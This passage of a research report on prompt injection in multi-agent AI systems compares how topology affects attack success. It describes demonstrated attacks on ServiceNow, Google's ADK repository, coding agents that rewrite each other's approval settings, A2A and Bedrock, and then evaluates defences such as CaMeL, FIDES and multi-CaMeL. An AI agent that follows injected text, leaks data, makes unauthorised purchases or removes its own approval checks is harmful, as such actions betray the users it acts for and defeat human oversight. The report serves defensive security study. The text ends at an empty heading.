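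Most of these differences shrink on stronger models. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful browser or coding tasks in any of the three topologies. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 1% of the browser tasks in the star, 3% in the chain and 5% in the mesh, the reverse of GPT-4o's order. Two open models remained much more vulnerable. Qwen3-VL completed 37% in the star and about 20% in each of the other two, while Llama 70B completed 35% in the star, 26% in the chain and 36% in the mesh. Desktop tasks were an exception for GPT-5.4, although none of its three topologies did worse than a single agent. That test had only 44 tasks, so a difference of 4.5 percentage points is two tasks.

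Hagag, Anderson and colleagues say in a summary of the study that they have no theory for the reversals, and they warn that indirect injection may interact with topology differently. In an injection attack the user's request is innocent, so seeing all of it would help an agent only if the agent noticed that a later instruction was unrelated to the request.

### Which explanations fit the results

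The table lists the differences between the studies that might explain the conflict. "Peers" means the mesh, debate, flat or randomly connected system in each study, or Round-Robin and Swarm in TAMAS.

| Study | What enters the system | What the central agent can compare it with | Attack fitted to the topology? | Result with a central agent, compared with peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Instructions in a page or file | The user's request and the plan | Yes | Worse |
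| Kavathekar and colleagues | Instructions in a tool's output | The user's request and the plan | No | Better |
| Wang and Saxena | False news | Three analysts' views and market data | No | Better |
| Miao and colleagues | Wrong answers from hostile agents | Its own answer and other agents' answers | No | Slightly worse |
| Huang and colleagues | Errors from a faulty agent | Another answer to the same subtask | No | Better |
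| Hagag and colleagues | A harmful request from the user | Nothing, since the request is genuine | No | Depends on the task |

**Instructions or false facts.** Hubs show no general tendency to relay instructions and filter out false facts. Such a tendency would reconcile Liang and colleagues with Wang and Saxena, but it doesn't fit the other studies. Kavathekar and colleagues used instructions, and their orchestrator did better than peers. Miao and colleagues' hostile agents spread false answers, and the hub passed them on. Wang and Mannby's orchestrators resisted explicit instructions but accepted forged records. Wang and Saxena's own results for a single agent also count against the idea, since conventional injected instructions changed 14% of its trading decisions and false information changed 62%.

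A hub seems to help when its job is to check reports and it has something to check them against. The trading star had both. The debate had three analysts and the same market data, but no agent had the job of weighing the analysts' views before the trader acted, and the debate gave no protection. More opinions are therefore not enough. They also have to be independent, which was only partly true in the trading star because all three analysts read the same news feed. An attacker who controlled most of that feed might do better than 10%.

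The attacker's knowledge of how the agents are connected probably accounts for much of the gap in success rates between two of the studies, which both tested Magentic-One running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions succeeded in 8% of Kavathekar and colleagues' cases. In Liang and colleagues' star topology, they succeeded 56% of the time for harmless diversions and 54% for harmful acts, but only 18% and 6% when the attacker lacked that knowledge. These lower rates are much closer to the 8%, but the tasks were different, so the comparison is rough and the match may be partly luck.

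An attacker's knowledge of the connections between agents explains how high the success rates are better than it explains which topology is more vulnerable. Even an attacker who did not know the connections succeeded slightly more often in Liang and colleagues' star than in their mesh. Hiding the topology is also a weak defence, because Liang and colleagues could reconstruct it with about 94% accuracy by sending queries designed to make the agents reveal their roles and connections.

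Wang and Saxena tested an attacker who knew that the target was a debate and added a forged consensus among analysts. Success rose from 83% to 100% against a single agent, but only from 97% to 100% against the debate, where there was little room for an increase. They did not test an attack designed for the star, where success was lowest, so the star's 9% success rate was measured against an attacker who did not try to get past the aggregator.

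An attacker who wants a system to delete a file needs to persuade only the agent that can delete files and any agents on the way to it, but changing a group's answer may require persuading a majority. This makes it hard to compare networks that reach decisions differently. In *Corrupting Ties*, the mesh and fully connected networks decide by majority vote, while one designated agent decides in the star, chain and ring, so a difference between the star and the mesh could come from the voting or from the connections. The attacker's goal does not explain the main conflict, however, because Liang and colleagues and Kavathekar and colleagues both tested attacks meant to trigger actions and got opposite results for the orchestrator.

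The evidence suggests that an orchestrator has no fixed effect on an injection. It tends to stop hostile text if it compares independent reports or if the text does not fit its plan. It tends to pass the text on if it has only one report and the attacker has made the text look like part of the task.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No published study varies these factors one at a time. A suitable experiment would keep the model, the agents, their tools and the honest tasks the same, and change four things:

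- **Connections:** a star with an orchestrator, a chain or a mesh, with no extra links in the star.
- **Hidden content:** an instruction to take an unauthorised action, or a false statement that makes the same action seem appropriate.
- **Checking:** a second source that the attacker cannot alter, or no second source.
- **Attacker:** one fixed text for every topology, or a text adapted to each topology with the same number of attempts.

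This gives 24 combinations. Reliably detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60% takes a little under 400 runs per combination, or just over 9,000 in total. Liang and colleagues ran 9,000, so an experiment of this size is feasible.

In the hiring system, the researchers would measure harm by whether applicants' records left the company. They should also record which agents repeated the hidden content, since in the trading study a story could spread without changing the decision. They would need to include honest requests that look unusual, such as a request to send a summary to an outside recruiter, because otherwise a system that refused every unusual request would appear safe.

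Each explanation predicts a different pattern. If the hub's position matters most, the star should always do better than the mesh or always do worse. If checking matters most, the second source should reduce harm in all three topologies. If the attacker's knowledge matters most, the topologies should give similar results for the fixed text and different results once the attacker adapts. If the type of content matters, the star should do worse than the mesh with instructions and better with false statements.

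All these attacks would begin with a worker, so the experiment would not measure how much more an attacker gains by capturing the orchestrator. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It plants the same instruction in the first agent of a chain, the hub of a star or an ordinary worker, and follows its effects. However, it uses different frameworks for different topologies, such as MetaGPT for a chain, CrewAI for a star and AutoGen for a mesh, so a difference between topologies could be due to the software. An experiment could avoid this problem by planting the instruction at each position within a single framework and rearranging that framework's connections, as Liang and colleagues did.

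## What attacks on deployed multi-agent products have shown

Security researchers have used one agent to misdirect another in several real products and protocols. All the confirmed cases are demonstrations of this kind. The closest published incident is the OpenAI–Hugging Face break-in, but no outsider had injected instructions into those agents.

### A support ticket in ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells companies software for managing support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can recruit one another when one cannot finish a task alone. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed that an attacker could exploit this feature by filing a ticket.

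Costello set up two ServiceNow agents that only an administrator could use: a ticket agent, which reads and summarises tickets, and a record agent, which can also create and change them. He then created a low-privileged user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and used that account to file a ticket with malicious instructions in its description. When the administrator had the ticket agent process this ticket, the agent requested help with the extra task. ServiceNow's Orchestrator, which finds the most suitable agent for such requests, passed the task to the record agent, which copied a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket.

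The attacker's account could not open the confidential ticket, but both agents ran with the administrator's privileges because the administrator had started the task. OMNI-LEAK got past access controls in the same way. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email data out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

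ServiceNow told Costello that it intended agents to behave this way, and it updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quotes him as saying the problem "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under the default settings. Those settings put agents published to the same channel in one team, where they can find each other, often without the customer realising it. The attack also requires tools that run without approval. Costello recommends requiring a user's approval for any record change or outgoing email, and keeping agents with powerful tools in a separate team from those that read tickets.

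### Two attacks on Google's ADK repository

Google develops its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents, in a public GitHub repository. Anyone can report a problem by opening an issue or propose a code change by opening a pull request. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how strangers could use the repository's public agents to start agents that Google had reserved for trusted contributors. Lisichkin works for Pillar Security, which sells security for AI systems.

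One public agent sorted pull requests, using three tools that let it read, label and comment on them. Google had given it an ordinary user account, adk-bot, with collaborator status. The reserved agents followed commands in any collaborator's comment, and the software could check only which account had posted the comment, not whose text had prompted it. Text in a stranger's pull request could therefore lead the sorting agent to post a command that the reserved agents would accept.

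A reserved agent could run commands on its host machine and had a token that let it edit issues and pull requests. With that token, an attacker could rewrite a maintainer's comment and post an approval in the name of the project's automated reviewer, making malicious code appear to have passed review. Lisichkin ran this attack in a copy of Google's setup, using his own accounts. He calls it the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system, although Costello had already shown something similar in a commercial product.

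Google accepted the report, tightened the repository's security and credited Lisichkin publicly. It declined to pay a reward because, after deceiving the agents, the attacker would still have had to trick a maintainer into merging the malicious code.

Soon after Lisichkin's discovery, the ADK team added two more agents with a similar weakness. One analysed issues as strangers opened them. The other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted collaborator asked. The analysing agent also posted as adk-bot, which the fixing agent trusted, so a malicious issue could make it ask for a fix. The fixing agent ran on a machine that held adk-bot's access token and a Google Cloud key. The developers had restricted the commands this agent could run, but Lisichkin found three ways around the restriction and, in his demonstration, sent the token to a server he controlled.

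It is unclear how much damage the stolen token could have done, because Lisichkin could not tell from public information whether it allowed changes to the main code. Google confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, in a project used only for managing GitHub. By 2 July 2026, a month after the first report, Google had removed the workflows that ran these two agents. Google judged the risk to be lower than it seemed because code passes through an internal import and review before it enters its codebase.

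The attacker may not have needed the fixing agent to steal these credentials. The analysing agent's environment already contained adk-bot's token and Google Cloud credentials, and the same script ran both agents.

### Coding agents that change each other's settings

Programmers often run several coding agents on one computer. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an injection could make GitHub Copilot edit its own settings file so that it stopped asking for approval, which could give an attacker control of the computer. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, writes that sensible agents can no longer change their own settings this way, but Rehberger then found that one agent could still change another agent's settings.

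An injection that takes control of Copilot could lead it to loosen the restrictions on Claude Code, which could then loosen Copilot's. One agent writes to a file and the other loads it, without any messages passing between them. Both act with the access the programmer has given them. Rehberger wrote in September 2025 that the tools' default settings did little to prevent this.

Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, rediscovered the attack before learning of Rehberger's work and found that it still worked even as agents got better at protecting their own settings. No vendor fix for the two-agent version is confirmed. Willison responded that he should start running coding agents in a locked-down container.

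A single coding product can also turn outside text into trusted instructions for another agent. Vaughan (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, summarises a study by He and colleagues of six such products, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. When the software around the model assembles a subagent's input, it can place a tool's output in the system prompt, where the developer's rules normally go, with no record of where the text came from. Ordinary software does this boundary laundering without a model forwarding the text.

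### An outside agent connected through A2A

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced, lets agents from different organisations find one another and delegate tasks. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do. Two agents can then hold a conversation in which both remember the earlier messages.

In October 2025 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling. A customer asked a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the assistant delegated the request to a research assistant that the attacker controlled. Before answering, the research assistant asked a series of seemingly harmless questions, and the financial assistant's replies revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the customer's earlier conversation. In another test, the financial assistant bought ten shares that the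 customer had not ordered. In an ordinary chat window, the customer would probably have seen only the news summary.

The research assistant had no access to the customer's account, so the harm depended on the financial assistant's authority to act for the customer. The research assistant was hostile from the start, so the attacker did not have to hijack an agent with hidden text, as the ServiceNow and ADK attackers did. The research assistant could also adapt each question to the previous reply, which a planted document cannot do.

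Unit 42 built both agents itself, so it tested how agents behave over A2A, not a commercial product. It found no protocol flaw for a vendor to fix. It recommends that customers confirm sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model cannot influence, such as a phone notification. Signed agent cards would prevent impersonation but, like signed messages, would not show that the sender was trustworthy. The risk is lower when one administrator controls every agent.

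An outside agent can also cause harm before any conversation begins. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes a host agent that reads other agents' cards to decide which should do a task. Malicious text in a card can lead the host to send a user's data to the attacker, because the card's text becomes part of the host's instructions. *One Agent to Rule Them All* identifies the same weakness.

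### A chat user and Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, lets a supervisor agent delegate work to specialist agents. Developers can add a router that sends simple requests straight to a specialist. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes attacks on a sample application from Amazon that gives advice on energy use. The application had a supervisor and three specialists, all running on Amazon's Nova Premier model.

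The attacker was an ordinary user of the application's chatbot, so this was direct prompt injection. Unit 42 first worked out whether the application had a router and what each specialist did, then got the supervisor or router to deliver its text to a chosen specialist. One specialist described its instructions and another described its tools. In a third test, the solar panel specialist filed a fraudulent support ticket requesting a refund and credits for the attacker, although it was supposed to file tickets only for solar panel problems it could not resolve. A person or another system would still have had to act on the ticket before anyone was paid.

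Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself and ran its tests with Amazon's protections turned off. After working with Amazon's security team, it confirmed that Bedrock's prompt-attack filter stopped all the attacks. It does not report trying to adapt the attacks to get past the filter, as a persistent attacker would.

Torkura (2026), in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, showed that the starter toolkit for another Amazon product, Bedrock AgentCore, gave agents an overly broad role. An attacker could use that role to compromise several parts of the service without having to get one agent to mislead another.

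### What an MCP connection can carry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the usual standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server answers an agent's requests and usually contains no model of its own, but a malicious server can still mislead the agent. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025 with a server that appeared to offer random facts. Its tool description led an agent to send a user's WhatsApp history to the attacker through a separate, legitimate WhatsApp server. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool, so the attack did not need approval for a new one.

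That attack crossed from one server to another but involved only one agent. A longer route would combine MCP with A2A. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin describes it in a June 2026 draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026). Hidden text would make an agent use an MCP tool against an internal service. The agent would then delegate a task over A2A to another agent, which would trust the request because of who sent it. Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting" and identifies it as a subject for further analysis, but does not report an attack on a deployed system.

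Mohiuddin's confirmed findings concern a simpler flaw. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five organisations repaired MCP servers after Mohiuddin contacted them. The servers fetched addresses supplied by an agent without properly checking where they led, so an attacker who steered the agent could reach internal systems. The flaw in Google's server received a severity score of 8.0 out of 10, and Mohiuddin rated JPMorgan's as medium. He had predicted in May that teams with no shared code would make the same mistake. The fixes support that prediction, but they are not evidence that an injection passed between agents.

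Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up with the changes. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July 2026 revision leaves more enforcement to developers. Authentication alone would not have stopped the attacks on ServiceNow or ADK, because the accounts involved were genuine.

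A group of attacks published in July 2026 also includes no confirmed case of one agent misleading another. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, covers four of them. In the attack on Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, another browser extension, which was ordinary software rather than an agent, faked a user's click, and Claude then read the user's email and documents.

### Where the attacks entered and which agent did the harm

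The table sorts the six demonstrations in which one agent influenced another by the place where the attacker's text or agent entered.

| Entry point | Demonstration | Agent reached first | How influence passed | Agent that did the harm | Authority used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted text | ServiceNow | Ticket agent | Request for help, matched by the Orchestrator | Record agent | The administrator who started the task |
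| Submitted text | ADK, pull requests | Public sorting agent | GitHub comment | Agent reserved for trusted contributors | adk-bot's status to start the agent, then the agent's own token |
| Submitted text | ADK, issues | Public analysing agent | GitHub comment | Code-fixing agent | adk-bot's token and a Google Cloud key |
| Content a coding agent reads | Coding agents | Any agent that reads the injection | Settings file | Another agent on the same computer | The programmer |
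| Outside agent | A2A | The attacker's research assistant | Conversation | Financial assistant | The customer |
| User's chat message | Bedrock | Supervisor or router | Delegated request | Specialist | The application |

In four of the six demonstrations (ServiceNow, both attacks on ADK, and A2A), the attacker entered through the agent meant to have less power. The exceptions were the coding agents, which have similar powers to each other, and Bedrock, where the attacker reached the supervisor or router first and a specialist did the harm. Both ADK attacks exploited the same account in one repository, and counting them as one case reduces the majority to three against two.

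The pattern almost disappears if privilege means the accounts and keys an agent can use. The two ServiceNow agents ran with the same administrator's privileges. ADK's sorting agent posted from a collaborator's account, while the reserved agent's token covered only issues and pull requests. Both agents in the ADK issue attack could access adk-bot's token. The A2A test was the only case in which the agent that did the harm clearly acted for a more privileged account than the one the attacker controlled.

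In the ServiceNow and ADK attacks, the first agent had a simple job but a lot of authority. ServiceNow's ticket agent got its authority from the administrator who started the task, and ADK's public agents got theirs from the adk-bot account. An agent that only sorted pull requests, using three tools, could start other agents by posting comments. Costello and Lisichkin both showed that an attacker can exploit this authority just by getting the first agent to ask for help or post a comment.

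The cases give less support to the idea that the orchestrator is the decisive agent. ServiceNow's Orchestrator matched a request to an agent, and ordinary software passed the ADK comments along. The coding agents had no orchestrator. The A2A test fits the idea better, because the financial assistant delegated the work and had the authority the attacker wanted.

### Criminal use

Criminals are interested in indirect injection, but there is no confirmed case of them using it to make one agent mislead another. Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. CYFIRMA's *EXPLOITATION OF MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL IN AGENTIC AI DEPLOYMENTS* (2026) describes recent threat activity against companies' AI systems and MCP, but it is a security vendor's general warning and does not document an attack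 between agents.

The best available figure comes from the security company Check Point, whose detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles. If the fivefold rise was in the share of prompts, that share was about 0.2% in March. A constant rate of false alarms could then explain at most a fifth of the detections in May, so most of the increase would have to come from something else, such as more attacks or a more sensitive detector. A detection also doesn't show that the attack worked, that a criminal sent it or that a second agent was involved.

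There is some direct evidence that outsiders test public agents. Lisichkin gave Google a log of other people's injection attempts in the ADK repository. In one, a researcher made the sorting agent repeat a harmless marker. The motives behind the other attempts are unknown. Unit 42 had not seen anyone use agent session smuggling outside its own tests when it published the technique.

### Why the published cases are a biased sample

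Researchers choose targets where they expect to succeed. Lisichkin looked into the ADK repository because an automated search had flagged a workflow with all the conditions for a serious attack. Costello chose which ServiceNow agents to deploy, and Unit 42 left Amazon's protections off. Researchers also rarely report failed attacks, so six successful demonstrations are almost no evidence of how often such attacks would work on a typical product.

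The choice of cases also favours attacks that enter through a low-privilege agent and do harm through a high-privilege one. If the first agent can do all the damage itself, a researcher has no reason to involve a second and will usually report an ordinary prompt injection.

Most of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. AppOmni (2025) announced a product to block prompt injection in Now Assist on 19 November 2025, the same month the press covered Costello's findings. Unit 42 recommends Palo Alto Networks products in both reports. The demonstrations are technically detailed enough to be credible, and Google and ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour in their systems. The researchers' commercial interest is a better reason to doubt claims about how common or urgent the problem is than to doubt the demonstrations.

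Other biases make the problem look smaller than it may be. Lisichkin could inspect Google's workflows because they were public, but outsiders cannot examine a similar system inside a company's private network. A company that finds an attack there may have no duty to publish it. ServiceNow classed its case as intended behaviour, so a search limited to confirmed software flaws could miss it. Google doesn't pay researchers for reporting attacks on its open-source code that require deceiving a person, so they have less reason to look for them.

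For a less biased estimate, researchers would have to select deployed systems at random, attack each one for the same length of time and publish the failed attacks too. *Agents of Chaos* partly met these conditions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a fixed set of live agents, each with an owner, its own virtual machine, and access to email and the chat service Discord. But the study's organisers had set up the agents themselves, so even a complete record of the attempts would not show how many commercial products share the agents' weaknesses.

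## Does securing each agent secure the whole system?

In the attacks on ServiceNow and Google's ADK repository, one agent read a stranger's text and another did the damage. One response is to protect every agent separately, so that nothing an agent reads can hijack it. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, gives a single agent unusually strong protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system entirely from CaMeL agents and found that hidden text could still hijack one of them.

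### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern, which separates a planning model from a quarantined one. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison describes the flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in his pattern: an attacker who tampers with the data can change where a document goes without changing the plan.

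CaMeL deals with this by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison's example is a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. The planning model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it fetches the email, it attaches a capability, a label that records where the email came from and who may read it.
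3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. If the policy allows email only to trusted recipients and the address is unfamiliar, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

The final check does not use a model, so an attacker cannot get an exception by injecting instructions into it. But someone has to write and update the policies. Willison is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, because he finds them hard himself, even after two decades in application security.

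### Fixed plans and data policies

CaMeL provides two protections. The first is control-flow integrity: the planning model writes the program before any agent reads untrusted content, so that content cannot add actions to the plan. The second is a policy check that limits what data the planned actions can use and where they can send it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a fixed plan does not provide the second protection. The plan determines which tools run, in what order and under what conditions, but an attacker can still influence the values the tools receive.

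Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, estimated how often a fixed plan would stop an attack without any policy. It should do so in 97 of the 144 pairings of a user's task with an attack in AgentDojo's banking tests. In those 97, the attack required an action that should never appear in a program written for the task, such as a payment when the user had asked only for a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, the plan could already contain every action the attacker needed.

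They then ran CaMeL with its data policies on and off, using GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. Five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs with the policies off, and none succeeded in 588 with them on. But the policies also reduced how many banking tasks CaMeL completed when there was no attack, from 67% with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5 to 37.5% with each. There were only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

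Two of the five successful attacks were of a kind that a fixed plan should have stopped. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with an option for each tool, so that the program could do whatever the file required. The plan already allowed almost anything, so the attacker didn't need to change it. Control-flow integrity therefore protects much less when the user's request is open-ended.

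Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a program might change a value only if an account balance is low. CaMeL labels the value as secret only if the change happens, although an unchanged value also reveals something about the balance. Another gap is in the code that restarts a failed program, which runs outside the interpreter. An attacker could recover a secret gradually by observing which attempts the policy blocks.

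Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language with a computer-checked proof that secret data cannot affect public outputs, except by affecting whether a program finishes. An agent written in it completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its policies, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. The agent's plan can exempt particular untrusted data from a policy before the agent reads it, and both successful attacks exploited such an exemption. The user had asked the agent to make a payment as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Removing exemptions blocks this attack, but it also lowered task completion by 10 to 13 percentage points on the two models that Garby and colleagues tested without them.

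### Microsoft's FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that also tracks data but lets the agent plan one step at a time. Every piece of data has an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. Combined data inherits the restrictions of all its sources. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

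The planning model in FIDES sees trusted results directly and can respond to them. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model process it. If the planning model opens the variable itself, its whole conversation counts as untrusted, and the policies block consequential actions such as payments.

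FIDES also allows a version of Willison's exception for answers chosen from a fixed list. If a policy permits it, the planning model can receive a yes-or-no answer about whether an email asks for a meeting, which can't contain an instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. With policies off, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies on, none succeeded against either, so the policies provided the final protection. Hiding data let the agent complete more tasks under those policies. Averaged over the four AgentDojo environments, FIDES completed 50% of harmless tasks with policies on, while the ordinary agent completed 42%, down from 84% with policies off.

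Developers can now use this design outside the laboratory. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework. Support for controlling delegation is less common. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) found that three of four popular agent frameworks had no built-in way to confine an agent's delegated authority if its model was hijacked, and the fourth had only a partial one.

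### Three protected agents and one successful attack

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent and assumes that the agent's user is trustworthy, but a worker's "user" is the orchestrator.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of the hiring system described earlier, with an orchestrator, a database agent, and a notification agent that could send emails and Slack messages. All three were CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2, with no data policies. The user asked the system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of the job applicants on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to send the applicants' data to an outside email address.

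| Agent | What its planning model read | Effect of the hidden text on its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The user's request | None |
| Database agent | The orchestrator's request for the records | None |
| Notification agent | The orchestrator's request to message Julie, with the summary inside it | An added step that emailed the data to the outside address |

The orchestrator's planning model never received the records. Its program stored them in a variable, had the quarantined model summarise them, and put the summary in a message asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole message as its user's instruction and wrote a program that carried out both the orchestrator's request and the attacker's instructions. Each agent followed the plan it had made from its own instructions, so CaMeL worked as designed in all three.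 The summary lost its untrusted label when it passed to the notification agent, a failure called boundary laundering.

A data policy would not necessarily have prevented the theft. If the policy trusted any address supplied by the user, the notification agent's interpreter would have accepted the attacker's address, because it arrived in a message the interpreter treated as the user's. A fixed list of company addresses would have worked, because it does not depend on knowing where an address came from.

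Protecting each agent did stop a different attack, OMNI-LEAK. Text hidden in the public table cannot make a CaMeL database agent add a query of the private table to its plan, so the attack fails at the first agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it five times on CaMeL agents with no successes, and the system still answered every harmless question correctly. CaMeL's design is better evidence than these five trials, because an attack that worked a quarter of the time would still fail five times in a row about 24% of the time.

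### What the proof establishes

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a general claim about hierarchies in which agents call one another as tools. If a hierarchy has at least two agents, and any tool in it returns untrusted data, the system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it individually. The proof makes two assumptions about what the agents can do:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some request will make the agent use the tool and return the result.
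- For any two of an agent's tools, some request will make the agent use one and then use the other with an input that depends on the first result. The two may be the same tool, and calling another agent counts as using a tool.

These are modest assumptions, since an orchestrator that could not use one worker's result in a request to another would be of little use.

The proof begins with the agent that has the untrusted tool. If that agent has another agent under it, some request will make it use the tool and then instruct the lower agent based on the result. Untrusted data has then shaped the lower agent's plan.

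If the agent has no other agents under it, it must have a parent. The parent can ask it to use the tool and then send it a new instruction based on the result. In the hiring system, the orchestrator might ask the database agent for an applicant's record and then ask it to look up the referee named in the record. Text that the database agent returned as data then comes back to it as an instruction. A system with an orchestrator and a single worker can therefore fail in the same way as a larger one.

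The claim is that at least one request breaks the guarantee, not that every request does. If the manager asks only how many applicants there are, the database agent can return a number and the orchestrator can pass it on without instructing any other agent. An attack can still fail after the guarantee is broken, because the next agent's planning model may not follow the hidden text.

The proof also depends on workers accepting free-text instructions. If the notification agent accepted only a fixed set of requests, such as "send this file to this employee", untrusted data might influence which request it received but could not introduce one outside that set.

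### Separate channels for instructions and data

Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' solution, splits each message from a parent agent to a child agent into instructions and data. The child's planning model reads the instructions, which are in ordinary language. The data is held in named variables that the child's program can use but its planning model cannot see.

In the hiring system, the orchestrator would put the summary in a variable and tell the notification agent to send it to Julie on Slack. The notification agent's planning model would write a program to fetch the variable and send it. Any instruction hidden in the summary would still reach Julie in the Slack message, but it could not add a step to the program that sends an email.

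The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, including replies from other agents, so the protection does not depend on the orchestrator's model choosing the right channel. The interpreter also keeps the labels on data that moves between agents, so a policy in the notification agent could still identify the summary as private data from the database.

Control-flow integrity then holds for the whole hierarchy. The orchestrator's plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as descriptions of its tools. Its instructions to the workers come from that plan, so the workers' plans depend on the same trusted information. The same reasoning applies to any number of levels.

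Untrusted data can still affect which part of a plan runs. Suppose the orchestrator's plan is to message the hiring manager if an applicant is available immediately, and to file the record otherwise. An applicant who lies about their availability can trigger the message. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They demonstrated it on agents that operate a web browser, whose plans often include closing a cookie notice. A fake notice inside an advertisement led the agent to click through to a malicious site. Plans for operating a computer are especially exposed because they have to cover many situations. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 in plans for AgentDojo tasks.

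LLMbda's stricter property would rule out branch steering that affects a protected action or output, unless the plan had exempted the data involved. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL does not meet this property. Multi-CaMeL also inherits CaMeL's failure to track what a skipped branch reveals, so in some programs an instruction could depend on untrusted data without the interpreter detecting it. It does not retry failed programs, so it avoids the problem with restarts.

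Their response leaves out another flaw that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's code, where inserting an untrusted value into text made the result count as trusted. Orchestrators often write messages by inserting values into text, as in the attack on the notification agent. Multi-CaMeL's rule can work only if its interpreter treats text containing an untrusted value as untrusted.

### Results on MultiAgentDojo

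Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo by dividing the tools in each AgentDojo environment among two to four workers and adding an orchestrator. For example, they split the workspace tools among an email agent, a calendar agent and a file agent. They paired every user task with every attack in the same environment and ran the resulting 949 cases on five models. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

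| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately prevented nearly all the successful attacks, but it does not guarantee that the whole system is secure. The remaining rates for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro amount to about nine successful attacks, and boundary laundering caused all of them. Multi-CaMeL's measured advantage therefore comes from those nine cases. They matter more than their number suggests, because an attacker who knew how the system worked could target this weakness every time.

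The attacks came from a fixed set that nobody had adapted to either defence, so the 0.0% success rate does not show that multi-CaMeL is unbreakable. Even for attacks like these, no successes in 949 cases is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The proof gives a better reason for confidence, but it covers only attacks that add actions to a plan and holds only if the interpreter enforces the rule correctly.

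The researchers left data policies off in every test, partly because the results would have depended on which policies they chose. An attacker who can achieve their aim within the existing plan, for instance by changing a payment's recipient, faces no additional barrier in this setup. The benchmark therefore tested the fixed plans and separate channels, but not the full protection CaMeL can provide.

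### What the protection costs

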